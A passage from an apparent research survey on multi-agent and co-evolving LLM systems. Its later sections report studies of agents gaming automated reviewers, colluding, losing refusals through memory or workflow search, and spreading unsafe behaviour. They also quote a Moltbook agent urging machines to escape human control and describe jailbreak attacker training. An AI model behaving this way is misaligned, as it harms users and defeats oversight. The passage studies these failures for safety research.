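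Teams built on strong models may still have some advantage. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the main test, the debating team beat the ordinary single agent on the harder set of questions by 3 to 5 points at every limit from 500 tokens up. This may be partly because equal limits didn't produce equal amounts of thinking. In one analysis with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, a single agent showed only about half as much thinking as the sequential team. Pro's single agent closed some of the gap when prompted to give a longer analysis first.

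With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential team alone failed 124 questions and the single agent alone failed 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things, which sometimes helped it find the answer and sometimes led it away from the question. In a separate test with the open model Qwen3-30B, Tran and Kiela replaced some of the words in the text the agents received with random ones. The single agent was still ahead when 30% of the words were replaced, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. They suggest that breaking the work into steps helps to filter out misleading material. Adding irrelevant sentences instead did not put the team ahead.

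### Searched teams against a simple vote

Humans designed the teams in those three studies. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared teams designed by automatic methods, including ADAS and AFlow from an earlier section, with self-consistency using five answers. The scores with GPT-5 are below, with the total cost, including the search, in brackets.

| Benchmark | Vote over five answers | AFlow | ADAS |
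|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 87.4% ($46) | 84.1% ($275) | 85.2% ($832) |
| HLE-Maths | 33.9% ($116) | 32.7% ($785) | 34.6% ($847) |
| SWE-bench Lite (programming) | 57.1% ($286) | 39.1% ($998) | 27.2% ($125) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.9% ($67) | 75.8% ($190) | 67.6% ($650) |
| SMFR (questions about share trades) | 57.0% ($478) | 56.9% ($901) | 20.2% ($427) |

The searched teams would cost less per task if they went on to do thousands of tasks, because the cost of the search would be spread over more than the 166 to 588 tasks in these test sets, but their scores wouldn't improve. Some of ADAS's scores may be too low, since Jwalapuram and colleagues cut its search from the usual 30 rounds to between 5 and 15 on most of these benchmarks to save money. AFlow had its full search and still never beat the vote.

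One reason is that AFlow often produced workflows that amounted to voting. Half of the 14 final workflows that Jwalapuram and colleagues examined ran a single prompt three times and combined the answers. In DyLAN, a system that gives its agents expert roles, GPT-5 agents agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. The roles apparently contributed nothing, since replacing the experts with identical general assistants raised accuracy slightly, from 53.4% to 54.4%.

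The paper's claim that automatic teams "consistently underperform" is a little too strong. On HLE-Maths with GPT-5, a team with a trained orchestrator scored 37.6% for $147, which was nearly 4 points higher than the vote and cost about a quarter more. The $147 apparently excludes the cost of training the orchestrator. On the science questions with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, DyLAN scored 75.7% for $0.90, while the vote scored 71.5% for $1.90.

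A hand-designed team for the share-trading questions did far better than any of these. Each question gives price tables and a list of trades, and the task is to find which investor could have reached a profit target first. One agent identified the investors and the target, others extracted prices and calculated profits for each investor in parallel, and an ordinary Python program managed the work and compared the results. With GPT-5, this team scored 96.5% for $555, while the vote scored 57.0% for $478. With GPT-4o, it scored 22.6%, about the same as the vote, because the model kept looking up and calculating figures incorrectly.

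The 96.5% shows how much a suitable structure can add. It doesn't show that the extra agents were responsible, because the Python program did part of the reasoning and the single agent didn't have it. A better comparison would let the single agent call the same code for each investor.

### Where a team can earn its cost

In June 2025 Anthropic reported one of the largest gains from a team. Its research system has a lead agent that divides a question among subagents, which search the web at the same time. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to name every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the list, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and never found the answer.

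The team's gain came at a higher cost. According to Anthropic figures reported by Constellation Research, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team uses about 15 times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many as the single agent. Anthropic attributes the success of teams mainly to their ability to use enough tokens. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The choice of model also matters. The Decoder reported that moving to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget of Claude Sonnet 3.7 did.

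This is still a serious argument for teams. A single agent may be unable to make good use of four times as many tokens, because a long search fills its context with old results. It would also take much longer than a team, so someone who needs a complete list today may be willing to pay for parallel work. The missing comparison is with four separate runs of the single agent, merged into one answer. These would use about as many tokens as the team, but they might search the same companies four times. If the team still did better, the division of labour would explain its advantage.

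### When both sides have learned

These studies mostly compare fixed structures whose agents don't learn. Jwalapuram and colleagues do include searched and trained teams, but they did not let their single agent improve itself. This gave the teams an advantage, which makes their poor results more convincing, but we can't tell from the study how much a single agent would have gained from the same search.

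For the systems in earlier sections, only a few comparisons gave a team and a single agent the same kind of learning. Bai and Shi tuned the prompts of both, and the single agent gained more on average than any of the four kinds of team. Cai and colleagues came closest to equal running costs. Their tuned team beat a tuned single agent by 2 points for about the same price, but the two used different models and the team's search cost extra.

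Reinforcement learning gave the teams better results. Feng and colleagues' trained teams beat a trained single agent by 4 to 6 points in mathematics but by less than 2 in search. MetaAgent-X had a 9-point lead, helped by examples from a larger model. The planning experiments by Zhao and colleagues had the widest gaps. Their trained single agent solved 47% of Plan-Path and 14% of Sokoban, while the trained teams solved at least 93% of each. Suppose a team writes eight outputs per task and the single agent gets eight attempts to match. If the attempts were independent and a program checked them, the single agent would solve 99% of Plan-Path but only 70% of Sokoban. Real attempts are rarely independent, so its true scores would probably be lower. Repeated attempts might therefore close the gap on Plan-Path, but the teams' lead on Sokoban seems to come from more than extra computation.

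The methods in Group-Evolving Agents and in Lee and colleagues' work on student models each produce a model or harness that can work alone. Their gains are therefore evidence about what an agent should learn from, not about whether a team should do the work.

A decisive experiment would start a team and a single agent from the same model and give them the same number of tokens for learning. Both would then get the same number of tokens for each new task, which the single agent could use for repeated attempts.

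## Why agents that adapt to one another can stop improving

A larger learning budget helps only while the agents are still improving. Agents that adapt to one another can keep changing without getting better, and their scores against one another may not show this. Researchers found most of the reasons for this by studying game-playing programs and small simulated agents, and have tested only some of them on language models.

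### Going round in circles

Suppose two agents learn to play rock-paper-scissors by taking turns switching to whatever beats the other's latest choice. The first agent starts with rock and the second with scissors, so the second switches to paper. The first then switches to scissors, the second to rock, the first to paper, the second to scissors, and the first to rock. After six changes, both are back where they started, even though every change produced an agent that always beat its current opponent.

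A programmer and a tester can cycle in the same way. While the programmer learns to pass the tester's new clock-change tests, it may forget how to handle leap years, and the tester can then go back to testing those.

The usual remedy is to train against past opponents as well as the latest one. Let r, p and s be the shares of past opponents that played rock, paper and scissors, and count a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Against the whole history,

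rock earns s − p, paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − r.

If the history is 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, paper earns +0.3, rock −0.1 and scissors −0.2. The agent chooses paper, even if its latest opponent plays paper, which scissors would beat. An agent that trains this way keeps changing its choice, but over time it uses all three about equally often, and no opponent can beat that mixture. Zong and colleagues describe a larger version of this method in AlphaStar, a 2019 system for a real-time strategy game. Its agents trained in a league with their own past versions, which prevented forgetting, and with opponents that targeted their weaknesses.

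In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a language model writes programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another in a simulated computer's memory. The programs did not cycle when each new one had to compete against all earlier champions. But the model itself never changed, and there seem to be no measurements of cycling among language-model agents that evolve their own prompts or weights.

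### When one side always wins

Two sides can also stop learning because one has become much stronger, which researchers call disengagement. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. If each of eight attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a group with both results is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is 99% when the programmer passes half of the tester's tests, 34% when it passes 5%, and 8% when it passes 1%. If the two sides' rewards are exact opposites, the tester also loses its signal, because it wins almost every time. Before Hillis let the tests evolve, his sorting networks had the opposite problem, because nearly every network passed nearly every test.

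The remedy is to reward challenges that are neither too easy nor too hard. In Multi-Agent Evolve, the difficulty reward was highest for questions that the solver never answered correctly, so the system needed a filter to remove unsolvable ones. A reward such as 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the solver's success rate, avoids rewarding unsolvable questions. It is highest when the solver succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Zong and colleagues list several systems that match the difficulty of new tasks to the solver's success rate.

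Matching questions to the solver's ability may not be enough to sustain improvement. R-Zero trains a challenger and a solver as separate copies of one model, and rewards the challenger for questions that leave the solver uncertain. *SPADE* (2026) reports that R-Zero still plateaus after a few iterations. Disengagement is one possible cause, but the solver might also be uncertain because a question is ambiguous. Developers could check for disengagement by recording how many groups of attempts contain both successes and failures, but no published study of language-model agents seems to report this measure for that purpose.

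### Settling for the safe choice

Agents that share a goal can get stuck too. The standard example is the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998. Two agents each choose A, B or C without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the number in the table. The payoffs come from *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), with the choices relabelled so that the best result comes when both agents choose A.

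| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent: B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| First agent: C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Against an unskilled partner that chooses at random, the first agent averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 with A, −7.7 with B and +3.7 with C. The second agent's averages are −6.3, −5.7 and +1.7. Both therefore learn to choose C, which pays 5 when they both choose it. The second agent can then raise the payoff to 6 by switching to B, and the first can raise it to 7 by switching to B as well. They stop there because if either tries A alone, both get −30. If the second agent plays only A or B, A is the first agent's best choice only when the second plays A more than 77% of the time.

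The hotel's programmer and tester would be in this position if a new date format suited them both better but every test failed when only one of them used it.

*Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this failure relative overgeneralization. Giving the agents a shared critic that receives both choices doesn't solve it. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that such a critic can learn that choosing A and A gives a reward of 11, but on average it changes each agent's policy in the same direction as a critic that receives only that agent's choice.

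The first agent does better here if it is optimistic and judges each choice by its best result instead of its average. A then scores 11, B scores 7 and C scores 6. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* applies the same idea by ranking actions as if the teammate will act as well as possible. The weakness of this idea is that one lucky result can make an action look good.

Papers such as *QSIM* (2026) still use the climbing game, but to test conventional reinforcement learning. A language model could pick A just by reading the payoff table, so a fair test would have to hide the payoffs. Whether teams of language models settle for safe choices during joint training therefore remains untested.

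### Conventions that strangers don't share

Agents that learn together can also come to rely on habits that only they share. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid each other by swerving left or right. Either rule works if both robots follow it, but robots from separate training runs may crash half the time because their rules can differ.

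Researchers measure this by comparing self-play, in which agents work with their training partners, with cross-play, in which they work with agents from other training runs. In the lever game, two players each earn 1 if they pull the same lever out of nine identical ones, or 0.9 if both pull a tenth lever that looks different. A pair that trains together can settle on one of the nine and earn 1. Players from separate runs who do this match one time in nine and average 0.11, so the tenth lever is the better choice with a stranger. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) trains agents to find such choices by shuffling the labels of interchangeable options during training, so that partners can't rely on arbitrary conventions.

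Agents trained through self-play vary in how well they work with new partners. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) cites work in which a 100% success rate in self-play could fall to 0% with new partners, but the agents it trained with a simple method coped well with unfamiliar teammates. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers' results in cross-play closely matched those in self-play. Practising with many partners may not be enough to prepare agents for new ones. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) found that agents trained with two established methods for varying partners still depended on the procedure that had produced those partners.

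Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on a small signalling game. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too, which reduces the reward by 5, signal with a light at no penalty, or quit for a reward of 1. Bob then guesses the animal, for +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or quits for 0.5. They earn 10 with the light if both know what it means. If they don't, guessing earns 0 on average, so Alice should remove the wall and secure 5.

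Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean a cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, each treating its own convention as natural. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy didn't help. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to only about 5%, and turned on the light whichever animal it saw. Newer models were not reliably better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

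When Hayler and colleagues instructed the agents to avoid arbitrary conventions, they consistently removed the wall. The same instruction reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games where players should develop a convention as they go, it kept the agents on the safe option.

Preliminary evidence suggests that not every mixed team does badly. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini 11.3 in the cooperative card game Hanabi, and mixed teams scored between the two.

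All these language models were prompted and had not been trained together, so the results don't show how much joint training adds to the problem. The closest evidence is from Zhao and colleagues, whose planning team's score fell from 96% to 6% when its two models swapped roles. But the swap gave each model an unfamiliar job, which could explain the drop. A cross-play test would keep the jobs the same and pair a planner from one training run with a checker from another.

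### Agents that become alike

Agents that read one another's work may start to make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of faults and the team decides by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the team misses 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of faults. If all three miss the same faults, the team misses 20%, the same as a single reviewer.

*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports this kind of convergence in language-model teams. Programming agents overlooked similar security flaws, and in a hiring task one biased agent passed its bias to others, which kept it after that agent left. Running the team with different random seeds produced only superficial variety. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attributes convergence to who interacts with whom, rather than to the agents' personas. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026)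 cites evidence that interaction alone can cause it, without shared training.

Shared training can add to the effect. When Subramaniam and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned one model on its team's debates, its answers became more alike, while those of separately trained models stayed varied. Weng and colleagues used another remedy, giving their group-evolving agents a bonus for solving unusual combinations of tasks. An older method is fitness sharing, which *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) traces to Rosin and Belew's 1997 work. It divides the credit for beating an opponent among everyone who beats it. If ten testers expose the same fault, each gets a tenth of a point, while a tester that finds a fault alone gets a full point.

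Similarity isn't always a failure. The Core War programs also converged on one general-purpose behaviour, which may be a good way to play. Variety is also hard to measure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends comparing agents' outputs but warns that different wording can hide the same idea. Checking whether agents fail the same tasks avoids that problem.

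### Evidence of a plateau

Zong and colleagues combined learning curves from published work on co-evolution and found that gains shrink as systems approach a plateau. To compare different benchmarks, they rescaled each score to

(score − starting score) / (best score − starting score).

After rescaling, scores of 40, 50, 54 and 55 become 0, 0.67, 0.93 and 1. Every run was also stretched or compressed to the same length. The curves were then averaged within each paper, and each paper was given equal weight. Some of the values were read off published plots.

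The rescaled curves show when gains arrived but not how large they were. A rise from 40 to 41.5 can produce the same curve as a rise from 40 to 55. Zong and colleagues also left out runs with no improvement, so the average curve doesn't show how often co-evolution fails. Researchers often stop a run when progress slows, which could make the average curve look flat at the end. The curves cover only co-evolving systems, so they don't show whether agents that learn alone level off just as soon.

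A plateau may also be temporary. FAMOU, the system in *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), evolves strategies for adversarial games. Over 400 iterations, it found ten successive champions, with long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. An average over many papers would smooth out such jumps.

### Evolving the evaluator as well

A rising score can also be false progress. Suppose a search produces 50 good patches and 950 bad ones, and an automated reviewer approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. It approves 45 good patches and 95 bad ones, so two thirds of the approved patches are bad. If the search builds on them, later agents can become better at exploiting the reviewer's mistakes instead of fixing bugs. (The next section covers changes that make agents less safe.)

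The Red Queen Gödel Machine is designed to prevent this by improving the evaluator too. Its name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do. The system builds on the Huxley machine, but each version in its archive contains working agents, evaluators, and a meta-agent that edits them. Changing the evaluator constantly would make scores impossible to compare, so the system divides the search into periods called epochs.

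1. One frozen evaluator grades the agents throughout an epoch.
2. Meanwhile, the search develops rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with human or objective verdicts.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it has a higher score on the anchor.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps independent results, such as those from program tests, and grades old agents again only when the search returns to them.

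The score in the third step is a cautious estimate, the 5th percentile of the evaluator's likely accuracy. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets about 0.64, and one that is right on 80 of 100 gets about 0.73. The second scores higher because there is more evidence for its accuracy.

Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a version of the Huxley machine whose evaluator never changed. DeepSWE, in the table, is a set of long programming tasks.

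| | Fixed evaluator | Co-evolved evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Research papers accepted by four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% |
| Mathematical proofs, average mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 3.73 |

These figures come from one search per method in each field. The DeepSWE percentages are consistent with a total of 112 test results, which would mean a difference of eight results. The gain in paper writing is larger, and the acceptance rate still rises from 25.7% to 42.0% when the co-evolved reviewer's verdicts are excluded. However, no human judged the papers.

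The fixed system's evolved reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, slightly less often than the lenient reviewer. The reward also penalises reviewers for accepting good AI-written papers.

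The new risk is that agents and evaluators drift together. A paper writer might develop a style that the reviewer overrates, and the next reviewer might share that preference. If the anchor contains no papers in that style, the test won't reveal the error. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of accepted edits changed code that the programmer and reviewer shared. Iacob and colleagues count this as an advantage because one edit can improve both, but a shared edit could also make both miss the same errors.

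The anchor limits drift only as far as its examples and measurements allow. If every measured accuracy is within η of the true accuracy on the anchor, then

true accuracy of new evaluator ≥ true accuracy of old evaluator − 2η.

If scores can be off by up to 3 points, a replacement could be 6 points worse than the evaluator it replaces, and several such losses could add up. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators drift when the anchor is weak or biased, and that a good anchor holds them to its own standard of judgement.

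### Tests for real progress

Playing against past versions can reveal changes that the current score doesn't show. The figures in this invented example are the share of tests that each version of the programmer passes.

| | Tester 1 | Tester 2 | Tester 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer 1 | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Programmer 2 | 85% | 60% | 45% |
| Programmer 3 | 55% | 88% | 60% |

The second programmer is clearly better than the first on the first tester's tests, but the programmer appears not to improve because it always passes 60% of the current tester's tests. The third programmer does well on the second tester's tests but has lost what the second programmer learned about the first tester's tests. Only the full table shows both the progress and the forgetting.

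Testing agents with unfamiliar partners can reveal private conventions. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) pairs agents from independent training runs in every combination, without further learning. Some partners should also be trained with a different method, since agents from separate runs of the same method may still share habits.

Another test removes or freezes one component to see whether it contributed to the gain. Swapping an old component into a finished system can mislead, as the SkillMAS experiment showed, because the other components have adapted to the new one. A fairer test keeps the component fixed from the start and gives the rest of the system the same budget to adapt to it.

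The last test needs an evaluator that played no part in training or selection, as the Red Queen machine's mathematics results show. After a longer search, its best prover averaged 4.33 out of 7 across three graders, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed prover. But one of the graders had evolved alongside the machine's prover. Without that grader, the machine's prover averaged 4.03, slightly below the human-designed prover's 4.08.

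## How agents evolving together can become less safe, and the safeguards tried

Even an independent evaluator can miss a loss of safety if it measures only how well a team does its work. A team of programming agents might fix more bugs every month while becoming more willing to write malicious software on request. If the tests never include such a request, the team's scores will still rise. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) define misevolution as self-evolution that has unintended or harmful results. They looked for it in four things an agent can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow.

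### What an agent can lose on its own

The tests of model changes covered systems that train on tasks they create themselves, such as Absolute-Zero, in which a single model writes coding problems and then solves them. Shao and colleagues put harmful requests to models before and after such training, and every model gave fewer safe responses afterwards. They also trained two models for 200 steps, testing them every ten, and found a gradual decline even though the practice material contained nothing explicitly harmful. An extra round of safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

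Memory can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B practised on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. With these notes, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code in the RedCode-Gen benchmark, down from 99.4% without them. Part of the drop may come from filling the prompt with programming advice of any kind. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also reports that stored experience can override safety instructions even when each item is harmless. Records of past refusals kept agents safer in its experiments, but could make them less useful.

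An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a single success. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent behaved safely for the first 50, then granted a refund that the customer had no good reason to expect and received a high rating. By round 60 it had come to associate refunds with good ratings, and its behaviour on the test questions suddenly got worse. There were only ten test questions, so the exact timing is uncertain.

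The tool test gave agents two similar jobs. In the first, they could write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive file. In the second, they could reuse it on a file that might be malicious. Agents built on eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, either because the tool was insecure or because they used a sound tool carelessly. The test doesn't compare agents with an earlier state, so it measures how often they write and reuse insecure tools rather than whether they became less safe.

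Agents also adopted public software without noticing the malicious code that Shao and colleagues had hidden in it. The model that refused most often rejected only 7.3% of the 371 samples. An instruction to assess safety first raised that to 69.0%.

### A workflow chosen only for its score

For the workflow test, Shao and colleagues used AFlow, the search method described earlier, with Qwen2.5-72B. The search started from a single step that writes an answer and ran for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming exercises. In the best workflow it found, the model writes three answers independently and a final step turns them into one.

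The table shows how this workflow and the coding agent with saved strategies responded to RedCode-Gen. The last column shows the effect of a simple fix. The coding agent was told to treat its memories as references and decide independently, and the workflow was told to pay attention to safety in the final step.

| | Before | After evolution | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved strategies: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
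| Saved strategies: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow: harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Although nothing about the new workflow looks dangerous, Shao and colleagues traced the problem to its final step, which could favour a more detailed answer even when it was more harmful. In one case, this step selected working code for communicating with an attacker's server over an alternative that only printed messages imitating malicious traffic.

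The number of attempts may matter too. Suppose each attempt ends in a refusal 36.3% of the time, and the final step returns a refusal only if all three attempts refuse. With independent attempts, this would happen in

0.363³ = 4.8%

of cases, which is close to the measured 5.6%. But a model's attempts at the same request tend to be alike, and this test used a setting that makes them more so. The close match may therefore be partly a coincidence.

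HumanEval contains no requests that an agent should refuse, so the score that the search maximised did not reward preserving refusals. With a penalty for each harmful request that the team carried out, this workflow might have ranked lower. The result comes from one search with one older model, which already complied with more than half of the harmful requests. It shows that changing the workflow's structure can weaken safety without changing the model's weights, but not how often that happens.

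### How unsafe behaviour spreads through a team

Several agents can also fail together in ways that one agent can't. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) distinguish miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, for example because they follow different private conventions. In conflict, agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, agents cooperate in a way that harms others.

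Unsafe behaviour can spread without collusion. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how a summary can turn a disputed claim into a shared fact, and how an orchestrator can treat another agent's guess as verified. Suppose a guest emails the hotel to say that the payment check is broken and should be removed. One agent writes "payment check is faulty" in the team's shared notes. The programmer reads the note, assumes someone has confirmed it, and removes the check. The note stays in memory, so agents that never saw the email can repeat the mistake.

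Dividing a job can also hide its purpose. The same survey points out that an orchestrator can build a harmful task out of steps that each look safe. One agent might export the guest list, another compress the file and a third send it to an outside address. Each can plausibly assume that another agent has checked the request, so none refuses, though a single agent that saw the whole job might.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) separates three questions: how an agent begins to act harmfully, how the behaviour spreads, and whether other agents reject or correct it. The third question matters because a team also has more chances than a single agent to catch a mistake. For example, a tester that objects to the missing payment check makes the team safer than the programmer alone.

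### Collusion among eight agents

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied how collusion spreads in a simple game. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B played three rounds, and in each round every agent decided whether to collude. If at least t agents colluded, their capital grew, by 20% in one version. If fewer did, the colluders lost 20%. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. After each round, every agent learned what the others had done and earned. The agents' weights didn't change, so only this shared history carried over.

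When t = 4, the untrained agents colluded 76.8% of the time at first. Using GRPO to train agents against collusion cut this initial rate to 35.7%, but the rate rose as the game went on. In one run with trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When t was 6 or 8, early attempts to collude tended to fail and collusion declined, often to almost nothing.

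The payoffs explain much of this pattern. An agent gains as much from successful collusion as it loses from a failed attempt, so colluding is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 50%. With t = 4, an agent needs at least three of the other seven to join in. If each has an independent 35.7% chance of joining, the chance of success is 48%. The trained group therefore started just below the 50% threshold, and one lucky success could raise the agents' expectations above it. With t = 8, all seven others have to join, so even if each had a 76.8% chance of joining, the chance of success would be only 16%.

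Training had a more lasting effect in a second experiment. Eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, some assigned to raise it and others to lower it. Untrained agents increasingly made proposals that went against their side, while agents trained to support their side continued to support it.

We'd need to compare a group with a single agent to find out what interaction adds. Han and colleagues did test single agents, but on a different task. They trained an agent with GRPO to use a programming tool for mathematics, then gave it easy problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool. Its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Because the tasks differ, we can't tell from these results whether a group abandons its training faster than a single agent. A fairer test would be to run the collusion game twice,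 once with a shared history and once with each agent seeing only its own results.

### Closed societies of agents

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed two closed systems of Qwen3-8B agents for 20 rounds. In one, a questioner and a solver trained against each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed topics and saved summaries of what they had learned. Both systems became less truthful, and attackers could more easily jailbreak them, or get around their safety training.

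In the system that used reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of responses to attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The system with a memory lost its resistance to attacks more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster. Wang and colleagues suggest that the system's summaries passed on and reinforced mistakes.

Their experiment doesn't separate the effects of interaction from those of repeated self-training either, because they report no comparison with an agent that trained alone for 20 rounds. Shao and colleagues found a similar loss in Absolute-Zero, where a single model both writes the problems and solves them, so the loss can occur without separate agents.

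Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that a society of agents can't keep evolving, remain cut off from outside correction and stay equally safe. Suppose a certain kind of refusal makes up one in 1,000 of the agents' outputs, and each round of training uses 500 outputs. The chance that a round contains no example of that refusal is

(1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ = 61%.

Training in that round then does nothing to maintain the refusal, which may fade. Rare but important behaviour could plausibly be lost this way, but the argument assumes that behaviour fades when it is missing from the training data. It also applies equally to a single agent. A more general step in the proof establishes that an isolated system can't gain information about human standards of safety, but doesn't show that it must lose any.

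The paper's other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one thread, an agent called for machines to throw off human control, and others praised the post and urged further action. Agents could approve one another's drift in this way, but a few selected threads can't show how common this is or that the agents had changed, since they might have responded this way from the start.

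### Training a whole team to resist attacks

One possible safeguard is to use co-evolution itself, by training an attacker and a defender against each other. Zong and colleagues list many systems that do this. *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a whole team. The attackers learn to write better jailbreak prompts, while the team's agents learn to resist them and still do their jobs. Each agent's reward depends on the safety of its own response as well as the team's final output, so an unsafe agent benefits less from its teammates' caution.

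The method calculates an agent's advantage by subtracting its group's average reward in that run from the agent's own reward. Suppose two of three defenders respond safely and earn 1.5 each, while the third responds unsafely and earns −0.5. The average is 0.83, so the advantages are +0.67, +0.67 and −1.33. But if all three respond unsafely and earn the same reward, each advantage is zero, so the formula provides the least guidance when the whole team fails in the same way.

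Pan and colleagues tested three-agent teams built on Qwen2.5 models. The table shows what happened when attackers inserted harmful instructions into users' programming requests. Each cell gives the share of attacks that produced a harmful final answer, then the share of agents that behaved unsafely at any point.

| Structure | Untrained team | Team with an added inspector | AdvEvo-MARL |
|---|---|---|---|
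| Chain | 22.3% / 28.5% | 8.0% / 7.6% | 6.9% / 6.3% |
| Tree | 29.1% / 29.0% | 10.3% / 22.0% | 5.1% / 9.9% |
| Fully connected | 34.9% / 60.9% | 17.9% / 39.6% | 14.9% / 40.5% |

Training helped in every structure, but in the chain and the fully connected team it was only slightly better than an inspector. In the fully connected team, about 40% of agents still behaved unsafely at some point. Pan and colleagues state that their method keeps this share below 35% in all settings, but their results include values as high as 50.4%.

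The inspector is an extra agent that checks every message, so it adds computation to each task. AdvEvo-MARL avoids this but requires training several models in advance. It lowered task accuracy by at most 3% with the smaller model and raised it slightly with the larger one. When one agent's instructions had been corrupted, teams whose members trained together were 12% more robust than teams whose members trained separately. All these tests used finished teams, so they don't show whether the protection would last if the teams kept evolving.

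### A feedback agent that learns with its partner

A system can avoid every harmful answer by refusing everything, so a good safeguard also has to leave harmless requests alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, trained two agents to manage both. One answers the user. The other checks the answer and, if necessary, suggests how to revise it. An answer earns 1 if it is safe and doesn't refuse a harmless request, and 0 otherwise. The main part of the feedback agent's reward is

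reward for the revised answer − reward for the original answer.

Advice that turns a harmful answer into an acceptable one scores 1, and advice that spoils a good answer scores −1. The feedback agent gets credit for an improvement only if it also labelled the original answer correctly. A separate language model judges the answers and labels, so both agents could learn its mistakes.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024. The table gives averages over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests that models often refuse.

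| | Harmful answers under attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a safety filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One agent trained by reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| The same agent with a safety filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Two agents without training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Two agents, only the feedback agent trained | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| Two agents, both trained | 3.7% | 7.6% |

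The safety filter blocked harmful answers but also increased refusals of harmless requests. The trained pair did best on both measures. Its feedback agent stepped in on 6.7% of ordinary requests, down from 42.6% before training, so most didn't need a second answer. On sensitive requests it stepped in less than half the time.

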